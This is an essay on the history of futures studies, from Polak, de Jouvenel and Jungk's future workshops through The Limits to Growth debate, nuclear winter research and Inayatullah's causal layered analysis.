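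Western Europe did not obviously decline after 1955 either. Its main powers stayed at peace for decades, and its economy grew very fast. A defender of Polak could reply that growth is not the same as cultural vitality, or that European unification was the new image he had been looking for. Either reply, though, makes the thesis harder to test.

A modest version of the claim still holds. Images are probably one cause among several, since people seldom work for something they cannot picture. Even this would be a warning to anyone who studies catastrophes, because a public that hears only about disasters may become unable to picture a future worth protecting. But fear of nuclear weapons led many people to join the peace movement, so frightening images don't always paralyse.

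### De Jouvenel's descendants of the present

Bertrand de Jouvenel was an unlikely companion for these men. Between the wars he had championed a planned economy and moved in French fascist circles. By the mid-1950s he was a pro-American liberal who feared the growing power of the state. The Ford Foundation, an American charity, paid for his Futuribles project, which commissioned essays on the future of democratic institutions. The foundation hoped the project would offer poorer countries a liberal alternative to Marxist planning. Jouvenel soon became more interested in how anyone can think about the future at all. Foundation staff complained that he had strayed from the grant's purpose, and they did not renew it when it ran out in 1967.

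In *The Art of Conjecture*, published in French in 1964, de Jouvenel called his futuribles possible descendants of the present. They were a much narrower group than everything that could happen, because each had to be reachable from present conditions. People had imagined flying for thousands of years, but an aeroplane was not a futurible until someone could trace a believable route to it from existing engines and wings. By the same test, human extinction in a nuclear war became a futurible between 1902, when Wells listed ways the world might end, and 1955, when Russell and Einstein could name the bombs, the fallout and the quarrel that might lead to it.

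The set of futuribles changes constantly, as inventions add some and decisions remove others. De Jouvenel denied that there could be a science of the future, because only the past supplies facts. But he maintained in *Futuribles*, a paper published by RAND, that there are rigorous ways of thinking about the future (DeJouvenel, 1965). By then the project had produced 83 essays.

He also had limited trust in knowledge of the past. Montesquieu believed that the Earth's population was falling every day and that the planet might be a desert in ten centuries, when in fact the population was rising. A forecaster who relied on Montesquieu's facts would have wrongly predicted the end of humanity.

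De Jouvenel valued conjectures because whoever makes one has to set out the steps from the present, and a critic can then attack a particular step. He wanted experts to do this in public, in what he called a "surmising forum", rather than anonymously as in Delphi. His method has a gap for anyone worried about rare disasters. A futurible has no number attached, so a list of them doesn't show which to prepare for first, and a danger that none of the experts can imagine won't be on the list.

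### Inside a future workshop

Jungk meant his future workshops for the people who would have to live with the result, whereas de Jouvenel's essayists were experts and intellectuals. According to Dayé, one inspiration was the Brazilian educator Paulo Freire, who taught poor adults to read through discussion of their own lives. Jungk and his colleague Norbert Müllert later wrote a handbook for the method, which has a short preparation followed by three main phases.

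The fishing town planning for 2060 could hold one. Twenty residents would meet in the school hall, where the organisers would have covered the walls with paper.

They begin with criticism. Everyone says in a few words what is wrong, a helper writes it up, and nobody may make a speech. The skipper says no one asks the crews about the quay. A school-leaver says there is no work in winter. A nurse says the ambulance can't get through when the coast road floods. The group sorts the complaints into themes and votes on which to take further. Suppose it picks the flooded road.

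In the fantasy phase, the residents turn the complaint into its opposite and invent as though money, law and technology were no obstacle. The one firm rule is that nobody may say "that won't work". Someone proposes floating houses, and someone else adds a hospital ship that stops at every door.

In the implementation phase they bring the obstacles back and ask which parts of the fantasy could exist, who would pay and who would object. The hospital ship may shrink to a store of medicines on the seaward side of the road and a fishing crew trained in first aid. The nurse and the skipper agree to take this to the health authority on Monday.

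The workshop produces a list of grievances in the residents' own words, a picture of something they want, and two people who have promised to do something about it. It also brings out local knowledge, such as where the ambulance gets stuck, that a distant expert would probably lack. It cannot give the town a median year for the first flood over the sea wall, with quartiles around it, as a Delphi panel could have.

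Future workshops have weaknesses too. A hotel owner can spare a Saturday more easily than a cleaner with two jobs, and the unborn residents of 2060 can't attend. The helper who sorts the complaints has some influence over the result. If all the participants underestimate a flood, their plan won't prepare for it adequately. Residents who have never lived through a particular danger, such as a new plague, can say what they would need and whom they would have to look after, but they have no special insight into how likely it is.

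### From Oslo to Paris

Jungk was already famous for *Brighter Than a Thousand Suns*, his history of the Manhattan Project, and he brought the same distrust of weapons planners to futures research. After a conference with leading American forecasters in the mid-1960s, he told readers of his German newspaper that the forecasters were cowboys or worse. He thought they were close to causing the clash they were predicting.

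In 1964, at the founding conference of a confederation of peace groups in London, Robert Jungk and James Wellesley-Wesley started the project that became Mankind 2000. Jungk later ran it with Johan Galtung, the Norwegian founder of peace research. Jungk and Galtung complained that governments, armed forces and large corporations had ordered and paid for at least four-fifths of all work on the future. They also thought that most developing countries had come to accept the rich countries' present as their own future. Whoever has insight into the future, they wrote, "also controls some of the present". They wanted futures research to become international and democratic as fast as possible.

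Their first conference met in Oslo in 1967. According to Andersson's *The Future of the World* (2018), the guests included Flechtheim, Polak and de Jouvenel, but also Olaf Helmer of RAND, members of the Soviet Academy of Sciences and a Czechoslovak group around Radovan Richta, who argued that socialism had to make room for individual creativity. Jungk asked whether forecasting and scenario writing, which had grown up in the "idea factories" of the arms race, could serve peace instead. Helmer was enthusiastic and hailed a new breed of "constructive utopians", but Erich Jantsch, another technological forecaster, told Jungk in a private letter that he would rather stay at home than be dragged into Jungk's whole world along with their shared subject.

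Students of conflict had asked how to prevent war, which they thought undesirable but very probable, while peace researchers such as Galtung asked how to create a lasting peace, which they thought improbable but deeply desirable. A hotline between Moscow and Washington may stop an accidental war this year, but it leaves both arsenals in place. A lasting peace would take several decades and require different institutions, and perhaps different values. Preventing war remains necessary in the meantime, because people have to survive long enough to build that peace.

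The organisers had hoped to hold their next conference in Hiroshima, but the Japanese Futurological Society, which was deeply involved in planning the country's economic growth, took the initiative, and the futurists met in Kyoto in 1970. By then the Czechoslovaks had dropped out, because Richta's group could no longer join such international activities after the Soviet invasion of 1968.

Nicolae Ceaușescu's government sponsored the third conference, held in Bucharest in 1972. Jungk ran a future workshop there, and the philosopher Pavel Apostol, a former political prisoner, was responsible for drafting a charter for a permanent organisation. Two of the federation's later presidents remembered the atmosphere as frightening. They told Andersson that a party representative objected to the "s" in "futures" because communist doctrine allowed only one future. The Soviet futurist Igor Bestuzhev-Lada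 was apparently threatened with prison when he got home.

The futurists adopted the statutes of the World Futures Studies Federation at UNESCO's headquarters in Paris in 1973. Both individuals and institutions could join, though the RAND group never did. Members did not have to agree on what the future was or how to study it. De Jouvenel's association provided the federation's office.

Despite its name, the federation had trouble representing the whole world. Its scientific committee turned down an invitation to meet in Tanzania in 1973 because it did not believe an African country could organise the event. In 1980 the federation had 152 members from Europe and 71 from North America, but 30 each from Africa and Asia. UNESCO twice refused it a higher status on the grounds that it did not sufficiently represent the world. The inequality that Jungk and Galtung had complained about was therefore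 also present in their own movement.

### The fear behind the hope

Andersson reads these thirty years as a struggle within futurology. Forecasters treated the future as already partly fixed, with traces that science could find, while their critics thought people make it through imagination and will. She writes that these critics wanted to save the world's future from the strategists' "prophecies of doom". Yet she attributes the whole subject, including the work at RAND, to a growing fear of disasters such as atomic war, ecological ruin and overpopulation, which the two sides largely shared.

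The argument about fear is convincing for Flechtheim and Jungk. Flechtheim wrote in 1968 that technology now threatened total annihilation but also offered people unprecedented forms of self-realisation, and Jungk's best-known book was about the bomb. The argument fits Polak less well, because he worried about a loss of imagination after a war that had already happened. It hardly fits de Jouvenel, who mainly feared an overgrown state. Dayé found many factual errors in Andersson's 2018 book, including some about Helmer and the origins of Delphi, so its details need checking, but the argument about fear does not depend on those details.

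Andersson also reports the critics' complaint that Delphi measured the probability of nuclear war without questioning whether it was desirable. This was unfair to Gordon and Helmer, who had called the risk intolerable and asked their panel how to reduce it. A better complaint is that so many of their experts came from RAND itself. In *Intellectuals Melancholia*, Beckert (2021) describes the divide as one of power, in which technocrats used images of the future to steer society, while the left hoped such images would free people to change it. This explains the quarrel better than a contrast between fear and hope, because both sides were afraid.

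Catastrophe was a strong motive in the visionary tradition, though not for everyone, and only occasionally its subject. The founders did not sort dangers by how many people they would kill or ask which ones humanity could recover from. In a future workshop, disasters belong to the first of three phases, and residents who spend all day discussing how their town might flood never reach the other two. Flechtheim came closest to making catastrophe a subject when he wondered what a small group of survivors could save from a doomed civilisation. He gave the question a few paragraphs, and his later work was about how to prevent such a catastrophe.

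## The Limits to Growth and its critics, 1972–1983

The best-known warning of global collapse came out of futures research. *The Limits to Growth* (Meadows, Meadows and colleagues, 1972) used a computer model of the world to argue that if population and industry kept growing as they had been, both would probably fall suddenly within a hundred years. The book has sold more than ten million copies.

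The Club of Rome, an informal group of scientists, businessmen and officials, had commissioned *The Limits to Growth*. In April 1968, Aurelio Peccei, an Italian manager who worked for Fiat and Olivetti, brought together thirty people from ten countries in Rome. They came to believe that poverty, pollution, unemployment and other world problems were so interconnected that governments could not solve them one at a time. The Club had ties to the futurists who met in Oslo in 1967. Hasan Ozbekhan, who had given a paper there on the world food problem, drafted the Club's first research plan.

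In 1970 the Club chose a different plan by Jay Forrester, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). According to *Modelling innovation as toxic (techno-economic) positivity* (MacNeil, 2025), Forrester sketched a model of the world on the flight home from a Club meeting and reportedly had a first version running within days. His former student Dennis Meadows then led the team that built the third version, World3, with money from the Volkswagen Foundation. Donella Meadows, a biophysicist, was the lead author of *The Limits to Growth*.

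### How World3 works

World3 traces population, industrial output, food, non-renewable resources and pollution from 1900 to 2100, with about a hundred causal links between them. The computer starts with figures for 1900, calculates how much each quantity will change over a short interval, and repeats this until it reaches 2100.

Industrial capital, meaning factories and machines, grows through a reinforcing loop because some of the goods it produces are new machines, which produce more goods. Julien and Freeman's *Malthus in, Malthus out?* (1974) reports that in the model, three dollars of industrial capital yield one dollar of output a year, and capital lasts 14 years on average. About a fourteenth of it therefore wears out each year, so industry must reinvest 3/14 of its output, about 21 per cent, to stay the same size. If it reinvests more, it grows and has more to reinvest the next year.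 World industrial output grew by 7 per cent a year between 1963 and 1968, a rate at which it doubles every ten years.

Balancing loops counteract change. If the population grows and nothing else changes, there is less food per person, more people die, and the population falls again.

Resource depletion can also make industry shrink. As the best ores run out, industry needs more capital to get the same amount of metal. Suppose mining and drilling absorb half of all industrial capital. Output is then half what it would be if all the capital were free for production, so replacing worn-out machines takes about 43 per cent of it. In World3, consumers take another 43 per cent, which leaves 14 per cent for farms, schools, hospitals and any growth. If mining absorbs still more capital, investment can no longer replace all the machines that wear out, and industry shrinks.

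Balancing loops could in principle stop growth gently, but in World3 they act too late. Meadows and colleagues explain this partly with a French riddle. A water lily doubles in size every day and will cover a pond in 30 days. On day 29 it covers half the pond, and the owner has one day left. If the owner needed two days to fetch a boat, he would have to start on day 28, when three-quarters of the water is still clear.

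The delays in World3 are much longer. A baby cannot become a parent for about fifteen years, and some carcinogens take twenty years to cause cancer. The population therefore keeps rising for a while after the food supply begins to fail. In the meantime, people may overwork the soil, leaving it able to feed fewer people than before.

### Three runs of the model

The standard run in *The Limits to Growth* assumes no great change in how people live. In 1970 about 95 per cent of the resources of 1900 are still in the ground, enough for 250 years at the 1970 rate of use, but use keeps growing. If a stock would last *s* years at today's rate and use grows at a yearly rate *r*, the stock will last ln(1 + *rs*)/*r* years. With *s* = 250 and growth of 4 per cent, for example, that is about 60 years. In the run, industry declines as resources become scarce, farms lose the fertiliser and fuel they depend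 on, and the death rate rises.

The team then doubled the resources. By the same formula, doubling a supply to 500 years makes it last 76 years instead of 60. In this run, industry grows larger and emits so much pollution that food production falls and the death rate rises abruptly. The team next added recycling, pollution controls, higher crop yields and reliable birth control, but growth in the model still ended before 2100.

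The modellers had to stop growth deliberately to get a stable world. In their first stabilised run, births equal deaths from 1975, and from 1990 investment only replaces worn-out capital. Industry uses a quarter as many resources per unit of output and emits a quarter as much pollution. Machines last longer, and society puts food, health and education ahead of factory goods. Average income settles at about three times the 1970 world average, roughly what Europeans then earned, and people live to nearly 70. When the team started a looser version of these policies in 2000 instead of 1975, the stable state did not last.

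The stabilised run depicted a preferable future, much as the visionary tradition recommended, and the modellers admitted that they used their own values to judge which results were better.

Donella Meadows and her colleagues also insisted that none of the runs was a prediction. They left the vertical scales off their graphs and trusted each curve only up to the point where collapse begins. Popular coverage of the launch in March 1972 nevertheless concentrated on the dire predictions, according to Hecox in *Limits to Growth Revisited*. Sixteen years later Meadows repeated that "we didn't make predictions". That is only partly fair to her readers, because she and her colleagues had also made the conditional prediction that, without major change, growth "will certainly stop within the next century, at the latest".

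### The Sussex critique

The economist Wilfred Beckerman called the book "a brazen, impudent piece of nonsense" (Purvis, *The Limits to Growth*). *Computation and the Human Predicament*, in American Scientist, judges that the most carefully argued rebuttal came from the Science Policy Research Unit at the University of Sussex. Thirteen researchers published it in 1973, first in the journal *Futures* and then as a book, titled *Models of Doom* outside Britain. The dispute over the warning therefore also took place largely within futures research.

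Julien and Freeman, two of the thirteen, examined the data behind the industrial part of the model. The 14-year life of capital came from figures for a single year, 1967. The way investment shifts between farms, factories and services as countries get richer came from data on 58 non-communist countries in 1968 alone, although World3 applied it to the whole world for two centuries. Julien and Freeman report that Meadows also tried a capital life of 21 years, that the model world then collapsed in 1970, and that he took this as a sign that 14 was about right. The trial also shows how sensitive the model was to a poorly measured number.

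They then mocked Meadows for recommending longer-lasting machines anyway. This was unfair, because investment in the stabilised run only replaces what wears out, so durable machines save resources without speeding up growth.

Outside Sussex, two economists made a similar complaint on the day of the launch. Resources for the Future's *Limits to the Growth Debate* quotes their newspaper review, which called the results "very sensitive to particular assumptions". The MIT team answered that different numbers would change the date of a collapse but rarely the overall pattern of growth and collapse. The Sussex researchers also ran Forrester's earlier model backwards and found more people in 1880 than in the 1970s. This is weak evidence against the model, because in a system where small errors die away as time runs forwards, they grow when it is run backwards.

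World3 also has only one population, with an average income and an average diet. If one region has half the food it needs and another of the same size has one and a half times what it needs, the average diet is adequate while the first region starves. The modellers acknowledged that they had left out national differences to keep the model understandable. Julien and Freeman thought this omission made the future look too fixed, because poor countries need not develop as the United States did.

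World3 also has no prices. When copper becomes scarce, its price normally rises, and people look for new deposits, recycle old pipes or switch to aluminium. In World3, as Hayes (2012) points out, the stock of resources can never rise. The modellers replied that price is only a step between a change in supply and society's response to it, so they had modelled the response directly. Julien and Freeman objected that prices do more than pass on a signal, because people often react to a price change in ways that amplify the original shortage or glut. If so, prices could speed up adjustment but also make it rougher.

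Christopher Freeman, who wrote the introduction to the Sussex book, thought technical change was the main point of disagreement. World3 included better medicine and farming, but the modellers introduced several other technologies by hand, each as a one-time change. In some runs, for example, pollution per unit of output falls to a quarter of its previous level in 1975. If output doubles every ten years, twenty years of growth cancel that improvement. The Sussex group expected improvement to continue. In their own run, new technology makes ocean minerals available, makes goods last longer, and improves recycling, pollution control and farming. The population then grows until at least 2150.

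The MIT team answered that putting "exponential technologies" into a model naturally produces exponential growth. They argued that new technology costs money, takes time to spread and can do harm, and that societies have to decide to adopt it. MacNeil sides with them and accuses the Sussex researchers of demanding precise data from others while taking progress on faith. He has a point, but a single improvement in 1975 is as much an assumption as an endless series of them. The outcome depends heavily on whether people can keep reducing the resources used and pollution produced per unit of output as fast as output grows, which neither group could settle in 1973 by running the model again.

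Marie Jahoda, the psychologist who chaired the Sussex project, worried that *The Limits to Growth* could paralyse officials who ought to be dealing with urgent problems. She thought their work on those problems might be the strongest balancing loop. But she also didn't want her own group's criticism to persuade anyone that no action was needed.

### The Latin American world model

A group of Latin Americans who had discussed the MIT work at a meeting the Club of Rome co-sponsored in Rio de Janeiro had a more basic objection. They asked the Fundación Bariloche, an Argentine research institute, to build a different model. The project's director, Amílcar Herrera, presented the model in 1974 at a symposium whose proceedings appeared as *Latin American World Model*, edited by Bruckmann. Herrera argued that the catastrophes other modellers predicted in 80 or 100 years were already "an everyday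 reality" for much of humanity, including hungry people in poor countries.

He also thought the main obstacles to a better life were social and political, at least for the foreseeable future. The Bariloche group therefore asked what kind of world could meet everyone's basic needs for food, housing, health and education, and whether people had the physical means to build it. They assumed an egalitarian society in which everyone takes part in decisions and nobody values consumption for its own sake. Rich countries would slow their growth and send part of their surplus to poor ones.

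In World3, investment broadly follows past patterns. The Bariloche model instead allocates labour and capital each year among food, housing, education and other sectors to maximise life expectancy at birth. Graciela Chichilnisky, who worked on the economic part, later set out the underlying mathematics in *Economic Development and Efficiency Criteria in the Satisfaction of Basic Needs*. The problem there is to reach acceptable levels of consumption per person within economic and social constraints.

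In *Catastrophe or new society?*, Herrera, Scolnik and colleagues (1976) ran the model to 2060. The food target was 3,000 kilocalories and 100 grams of protein per person per day. If the new policies began in 1980, Latin America could meet the basic needs in the early 1990s and Africa about fifteen years later. Asia had more difficulty because it ran short of farmland.

These dates show what might have been materially possible, not how likely it was, because the model assumes that the political change Herrera considered the hardest part has already happened. World3 has nearly the opposite weakness, since its standard run assumes that people keep the same values even as society collapses. The Bariloche group thought better living conditions would slow population growth, and the MIT team had also built a link between rising incomes and lower birth rates into World3.

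### World3 and the data

More than fifty years of data now exist to compare with the 1972 runs. The MIT team wrote that there would be around 7 billion people in thirty years. MacNeil puts the actual figure for 2002 at about 6.3 billion, and the population passed 7 billion around 2010. The team also calculated that if death rates kept falling and birth rates did not, the population would quadruple between 1970 and 2030, to more than 14 billion. In 2026 it is a little over 8 billion, because birth rates fell a great deal.

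Graham Turner, an Australian researcher, compared the model's runs with data in 2008 and 2014 and found that the standard run fitted best. Herrington (2022) describes how the data's poor match with the stabilised run led her to make a new comparison in 2020, using a later version of World3. Resilience reports that the standard run still fitted well in her study, but the two closest were the run with doubled resources and a run with exceptionally fast technical progress. Growth stops at about the present time in both, but the doubled-resources run ends in collapse, while the other has milder declines.

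In 2023 Arjuna Nebel and colleagues recalibrated World3, adjusting its parameters to match the historical data more closely. The model still produced overshoot and collapse, but most of the peaks were higher and came a few years later. One of the parameters they changed most was the lifetime of industrial capital, which Julien and Freeman had singled out in 1974.

This is decent evidence that the 1972 team described the growth phase fairly well, and it refutes the common claim that they predicted a collapse by 2000. It is much weaker evidence that a collapse is coming. The main runs stay close together until about 2020, so it is hard to distinguish between them using earlier data, and almost any model of steady growth would have fitted that data quite well. A recalibrated model fits the past partly because researchers adjusted it to. Nebel and colleagues themselves warned against relying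 on the curves after the peak, since people may behave differently once decline begins. Resources and pollution are also hard to measure as single quantities, so researchers use stand-ins such as carbon dioxide.

The next two decades should be a better test of the standard run. A long fall in world industrial output caused by rising resource costs would support the run far more strongly than fifty years of growth that matched it. If output is still growing strongly in the 2040s, the run will look wrong.

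### Nuclear winter

The MIT team left wars and epidemics out of World3, reasoning that these could only end growth sooner. Ten years later, atmospheric and planetary scientists working largely outside futures studies began to model what a nuclear war would do to the climate. In 1982 Paul Crutzen and John Birks calculated that smoke from burning forests and cities could block much of the sunlight. In December 1983 Richard Turco, Owen Toon, Thomas Ackerman, James Pollack and Carl Sagan published the study in *Science* that made "nuclear winter" famous. Some of them had studied dust storms on Mars.

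Their theory, with the famine that later researchers have studied in more detail, has four steps:

1. Nuclear explosions set fire to cities, refineries and fuel stores.
2. The fires send up black, sooty smoke. If it reaches the stratosphere, rain cannot wash it out.
3. The soot absorbs sunlight, and the ground below becomes dark, cold and dry.
4. Crops fail, even in countries that took no part in the war, and people starve.

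Few scientists doubt that enough soot at that height would cool the Earth, since large volcanic eruptions also cool it by blocking sunlight. Scientists disagree about how much soot a war would produce and how high it would rise.

In the main case of the 1983 study, a 5,000-megaton war lowered inland temperatures to between −15 and −25 °C. The study modeled the atmosphere as a single column of air, without the winds that would bring warmth from the oceans. In 1986 Starley Thompson and Stephen Schneider used a three-dimensional model and found a summer cooling of roughly 10 to 15 °C, closer to autumn than to winter. That would still be a disaster for farmers, because a few cold nights at the wrong time can ruin a rice crop.

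In more recent models, the sun heats the soot, which rises further and stays up for years. Lili Xia and colleagues estimated in 2022 that famine could kill more than two billion people after a war between India and Pakistan, and more than five billion after one between the United States and Russia. They assumed 47 million tonnes of soot in the first case, 150 million in the second, and no international trade in food in either. In 2018, Jon Reisner and colleagues at Los Alamos, an American weapons laboratory, had simulated the fires from a smaller war between India and Pakistan and found that little of the soot would reach the stratosphere. Critics replied that the simulated neighbourhood contained too little to burn. In 2025 the US National Academies reviewed the whole chain of effects and found large uncertainties throughout, so the estimates of famine deaths are best read as conditional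 on the amount of soot.

Even five billion deaths would leave some three billion survivors, but in a companion article in 1983, Paul Ehrlich and others wrote that they could not exclude human extinction. In a *Foreign Affairs* essay that winter, Sagan estimated that if humanity could otherwise last ten million years, a war that killed everyone would also prevent the births of about 500 trillion people. By that measure, it would be a million times worse than a war that killed hundreds of millions. Derek Parfit published his own comparison of the two kinds of war the following year.

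## The turn to interpretation in futures studies, 1980–2000

While modellers argued over when growth would end, some futures scholars stopped treating prediction as their main task. They began to ask what statements about the future mean and whose interests they serve, and their work became the interpretive tradition of futures studies. A demographer given a forecast of ten billion people would check the birth rates, but these scholars asked why the forecaster had counted people rather than, say, how much each person consumes, and what governments would do with the number.

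### Doubts about prediction

Some futurists thought prediction didn't work. Dator, who ran the futures programme at the University of Hawai'i, advised people to run from anyone who claims to know the future. He still thought the future was worth studying, as long as nobody expected certainty.

The Italian sociologist Eleonora Barbieri Masini gave a more historical reason in *Futures Studies and the Trends Towards Unity and Diversity* (1997). After the Second World War, forecasters extended past trends and expected more and better of the same, and their work looked objective. She argues that the events of the 1970s and 1980s, including the upheavals in Eastern Europe, showed that this work had always depended on values and on its historical moment. Failed forecasts are weak evidence for this, because a neutral forecast can fail too. Her case is stronger if it rests on what forecasters chose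 to measure, since they cannot learn from data which trends matter.

Richard Slaughter, a British futurist who moved to Australia, read science fiction as a boy and began to worry about economic growth and consumerism while working in Bermuda. A university course on alternative futures gave him a way to connect these concerns. In *Stumbling towards the light* (Slaughter, 2021), he recalls that his first paper for the journal *Futures*, in 1987, traced the nuclear threat to "developmental pathologies" in people and organisations, not to the technology itself. While RAND's panel had estimated how a war might start, Slaughter wanted to know what was wrong with the societies that had built the weapons. He thought mainstream futures work overlooked "half of reality", meaning people's inner lives and cultures.

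Chris Riedy, an Australian who moved from engineering into futures work, went through the change later. He could show that a particular future was feasible, but he began to doubt that showing this would make it happen. He came to see the future as politically contested, and he credits Slaughter and Sohail Inayatullah with helping him make sense of that.

### Inayatullah's three approaches

Inayatullah studied under Dator in a divided politics department. Some members wanted the study of politics to be more like natural science. Others were poststructuralists, influenced by the French philosopher Michel Foucault, who held that the categories people use to describe the world are products of history and power. In *Deconstructing and reconstructing the future* (Inayatullah, 1990), he divided work on the future into predictive, interpretive (or cultural) and critical approaches, with population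 as his favourite example.

A predictive researcher asks how many people there will be. A good result is an accurate forecast, or at least a warning that reaches officials or companies early enough for them to act.

An interpretive researcher asks what population means in different cultures. Someone who takes "go forth and multiply" as a command will see a rising birth rate differently from a women's group discussing who does the work of raising children. The research succeeds if such people understand one another better and can describe futures they want.

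A critical researcher asks how population came to be seen as the problem, and who gains when a government worries about birth rates and ignores consumption. The work succeeds when people see a familiar category as a choice and notice policies they had not considered. Inayatullah called this "undefining" the future.

In an undated essay, Inayatullah argues that choosing among the three approaches is a political decision and not a matter of finding the truth. This is too strong, because a council deciding how high to build a sea wall needs an estimate of the flood, whatever its politics. His own preference for combining all three is more sensible.

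Slaughter's similar scheme influenced Inayatullah's later work. In *Beyond the Mundane*, Slaughter (2004) separates "pop futurism", which is mostly about gadgets, from problem-oriented work, which leads to new laws and regulations, and from critical work, which examines the beliefs underneath both. For example, a pop futurist would list pollution among the world's troubles, a problem-oriented analyst would draft a rule on emissions, and a critical futurist would examine the belief that growth is good.

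Slaughter harshly criticized American futurists. He found the Millennium Project, an international network that publishes an annual report called *State of the Future*, broad but shallow, and its lessons from history banal, such as "war is part of the global prospect". He was harsher still about the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who had predicted that computers would surpass human minds and that people would transfer their minds into machines. Slaughter called this a late-industrial fantasy and said Kurzweil knew a great deal about technology but little about people.

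That may be a fair description of Kurzweil's outlook, but it doesn't show which of his forecasts were wrong. His forecast that artificial intelligence would become a reality has held up much better than his forecast about transferring minds, although both came from the same worldview. A critic can explain why a forecaster finds a future attractive without knowing whether it will happen.

### Masini's visions

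Masini also wanted an alternative to extrapolation, but she was closer to Fred Polak and Robert Jungk, who had argued for images of a better future. She contrasted extrapolation with utopia, which usually contradicts the world its author lives in, as when Thomas More imagined an equal society at a time when equality was highly improbable. She placed what she called vision between the two. In this approach, people set a goal in the future and search the present for signs that it is getting closer or further away. She included goals that people fear, so her method could in principle apply to a catastrophe.

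Masini thought these visions should come from many cultures, because the growing similarity of people's lives around the world was partly superficial. In a study of Italian families in Canada, she found that they had fitted in very well at work and school but kept the customs of Italy, and even of their own region, for births, marriages and deaths. A planner who looked only at jobs and schooling would have missed what these families most wanted to preserve.

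She also argued that Western science had overlooked Hindu, ancient Chinese and other systems of knowledge that might help solve problems. This is plausible, but she gave no example of a problem that one of them had solved, and any remedy would still need testing. She recognized that diversity is not always benign, and mentioned the war in the former Yugoslavia, where people violently refused to live beside those who differed from them. Collecting visions from many cultures does not settle what to do when those visions conflict.

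### Causal layered analysis

Inayatullah turned the critical approach into a workshop method, causal layered analysis. In *The Causal Layered Analysis (CLA) Reader*, Inayatullah (2004) traces the method to several teachers. He took from Johan Galtung the idea that deep cultural codes underlie what nations do, and from the Indian spiritual teacher P. R. Sarkar the idea that the mind has layers. He drew much of the rest from Foucault and Slaughter. Dator praised the method as "the first major new futures theory and method since Delphi".

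Inayatullah and a colleague, Tony Stevenson, first presented it at a World Futures Studies Federation course in Thailand in 1993, where the participants discussed Bangkok's traffic. Inayatullah (1998), in *Causal Layered Analysis*, reports what they came up with at each of the four levels:

1. The litany consists of headlines and bare numbers, often exaggerated. The problem at this level was traffic and the pollution it causes, and the solution was to hire transport consultants.
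2. Social causes are the economic, political and historical factors that policy analysts discuss. Bangkok had too few roads, so the city should build more (and drivers should get mobile phones in the meantime).
3. The worldview is the set of beliefs that makes those causes seem normal. The participants blamed Thailand's model of industrial growth and a "big city outlook", inherited from colonialism, in which wealth is in the city and rural people are idiots. They proposed to decentralise the economy so that people would not feel they had to leave home.
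4. Myth and metaphor are the stories and images beneath the beliefs. The participants looked for new images of what it means to be Thai, ones that value farming, local self-reliance and the country's many traditions.

Who is expected to act also changes from level to level. At the first level, everyone waits for the government or a company to act. At the second, several organisations form a partnership; at the third, voluntary associations take over; and at the fourth, leaders and artists do the work. Inayatullah wants participants to return to the upper levels afterwards and use what they found to write better policy. He warns that they can otherwise spend so long questioning a problem that they never design anything.

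The Bangkok group did widen its options, since consultants hired to study traffic would probably not have proposed reviving the villages. But a deeper answer isn't necessarily more useful. In 1999 Bangkok opened an elevated railway, a second-level solution that required no new idea of what it means to be Thai. The city's roads are still crowded, so supporters of the deeper answer can argue that the railway was not enough.

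Inayatullah called a workshop with the senior managers of an Australian university the most difficult and least satisfying of all his layered analyses. The managers met to discuss a cut in government funding and could hardly get beyond the language of budgets, because everyone's job depended on the funding. They still produced four scenarios, including the collapse of the country's university system.

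### The four levels applied to nuclear famine

In a note to his 1998 paper, Inayatullah cites *The Limits to Growth* as a modern example of the "fearmonger", the futurist who warns that the end is near. He places such warnings at the level of the litany but adds that people who believe them and act may prevent the disaster.

The following invented example applies the method to the estimate that more than five billion people could starve after a nuclear war between the United States and Russia.

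The litany level contains only the number, which leaves most readers feeling helpless. The social causes include arsenals, burning cities, soot, failed harvests and the collapse of the grain trade that the estimate assumes. Responses at this level include arms control and food reserves. The worldview is that states are entitled to protect themselves by threatening each other's cities, and that famine in countries outside the conflict is a side effect. Someone from one of those countries might ask why it has no say. At the level of metaphor, allies of a nuclear power speak of sheltering under its "umbrella". The metaphor is a poor one because an umbrella doesn't harm the neighbours, whereas smoke from nuclear weapons could ruin harvests on other continents. Someone might propose a shared granary as an alternative metaphor.

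The exercise draws attention to who would bear the risk and who decides about it, which an atmospheric model cannot do. But it does not estimate the probability of war or how much soot would reach the stratosphere. Two people could agree on all four levels while one puts the chance of such a war this century at 1 per cent and the other at 30, and they would probably disagree about how much to spend on food reserves. The same limit applies to critics who later interpreted the idea of existential risk in this way.

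### Can an interpretation be wrong?

In 1998, Inayatullah wrote of his method that "answers are neither right nor wrong." He wanted a dialogue between the levels. But he also rejected the postmodern view that every perspective is equally valid, so he needed some way to tell a good interpretation from a bad one.

One way to assess an interpretation is to break it into separate claims. The Bangkok group made a historical claim when it traced the big-city outlook to colonialism. That claim is doubtful as it stands because Thailand was never a European colony, though a defender could reply that European powers influenced the country anyway. The group also made a claim about motives, that people leave their villages partly because they have learned to look down on village life. A researcher could test this by asking migrants whether they would go home for the same wage. If most would, contempt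 for village life is probably not why they left. The group's preference for a local economy is a value, which evidence can inform but not prove true or false.

Claims about unconscious myths are much harder to check. If the migrants deny that they despise the countryside, an analyst can answer that they hold the myth unconsciously. Inayatullah writes that people who benefit from the present system will find his method uncomfortable because it reveals their interests. They often will, but people also feel uncomfortable when someone describes them wrongly, so their discomfort is not evidence that the analysis is correct.

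In *The shining* (2026), the philosopher Veli Virmajoki of the Finland Futures Research Centre asks how researchers know that the layers they find really structure people's thinking, and what could count as evidence that a particular metaphor shapes a group's ideas about the future. He is otherwise friendly to the method, and he leaves both questions open. A reasonable start would be to give the same interviews to two teams working separately. If they found quite different myths, at least one team would probably be reading its own opinions into the transcripts. If they found the same myths, they could try to predict which policies the interviewees would reject.

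### Objections from other futurists

The American futurist Peter Bishop objected that causal layered analysis treats the deeper levels as better than the litany. Inayatullah conceded that the method places a "higher" value on depth, but said that staying at the level of myth and ignoring data and institutions would be disastrous. He also expected any new society, however humane, to eventually produce its own unquestioned litany.

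Riedy made a related objection from integral theory, which was devised by the American writer Ken Wilber. Integral theorists look at everything from four perspectives, the outside and inside of both the individual and the group. For climate change these would be trends in emissions, energy systems, each person's values and the shared ways of talking that hold back action. In *An Integral extension of causal layered analysis*, Riedy argues that Inayatullah's layers mix different kinds of category, since the first two describe behaviour and systems from the outside and the last two describe shared culture. Riedy concludes that by calling the last two deeper, Inayatullah favours cultural explanations.

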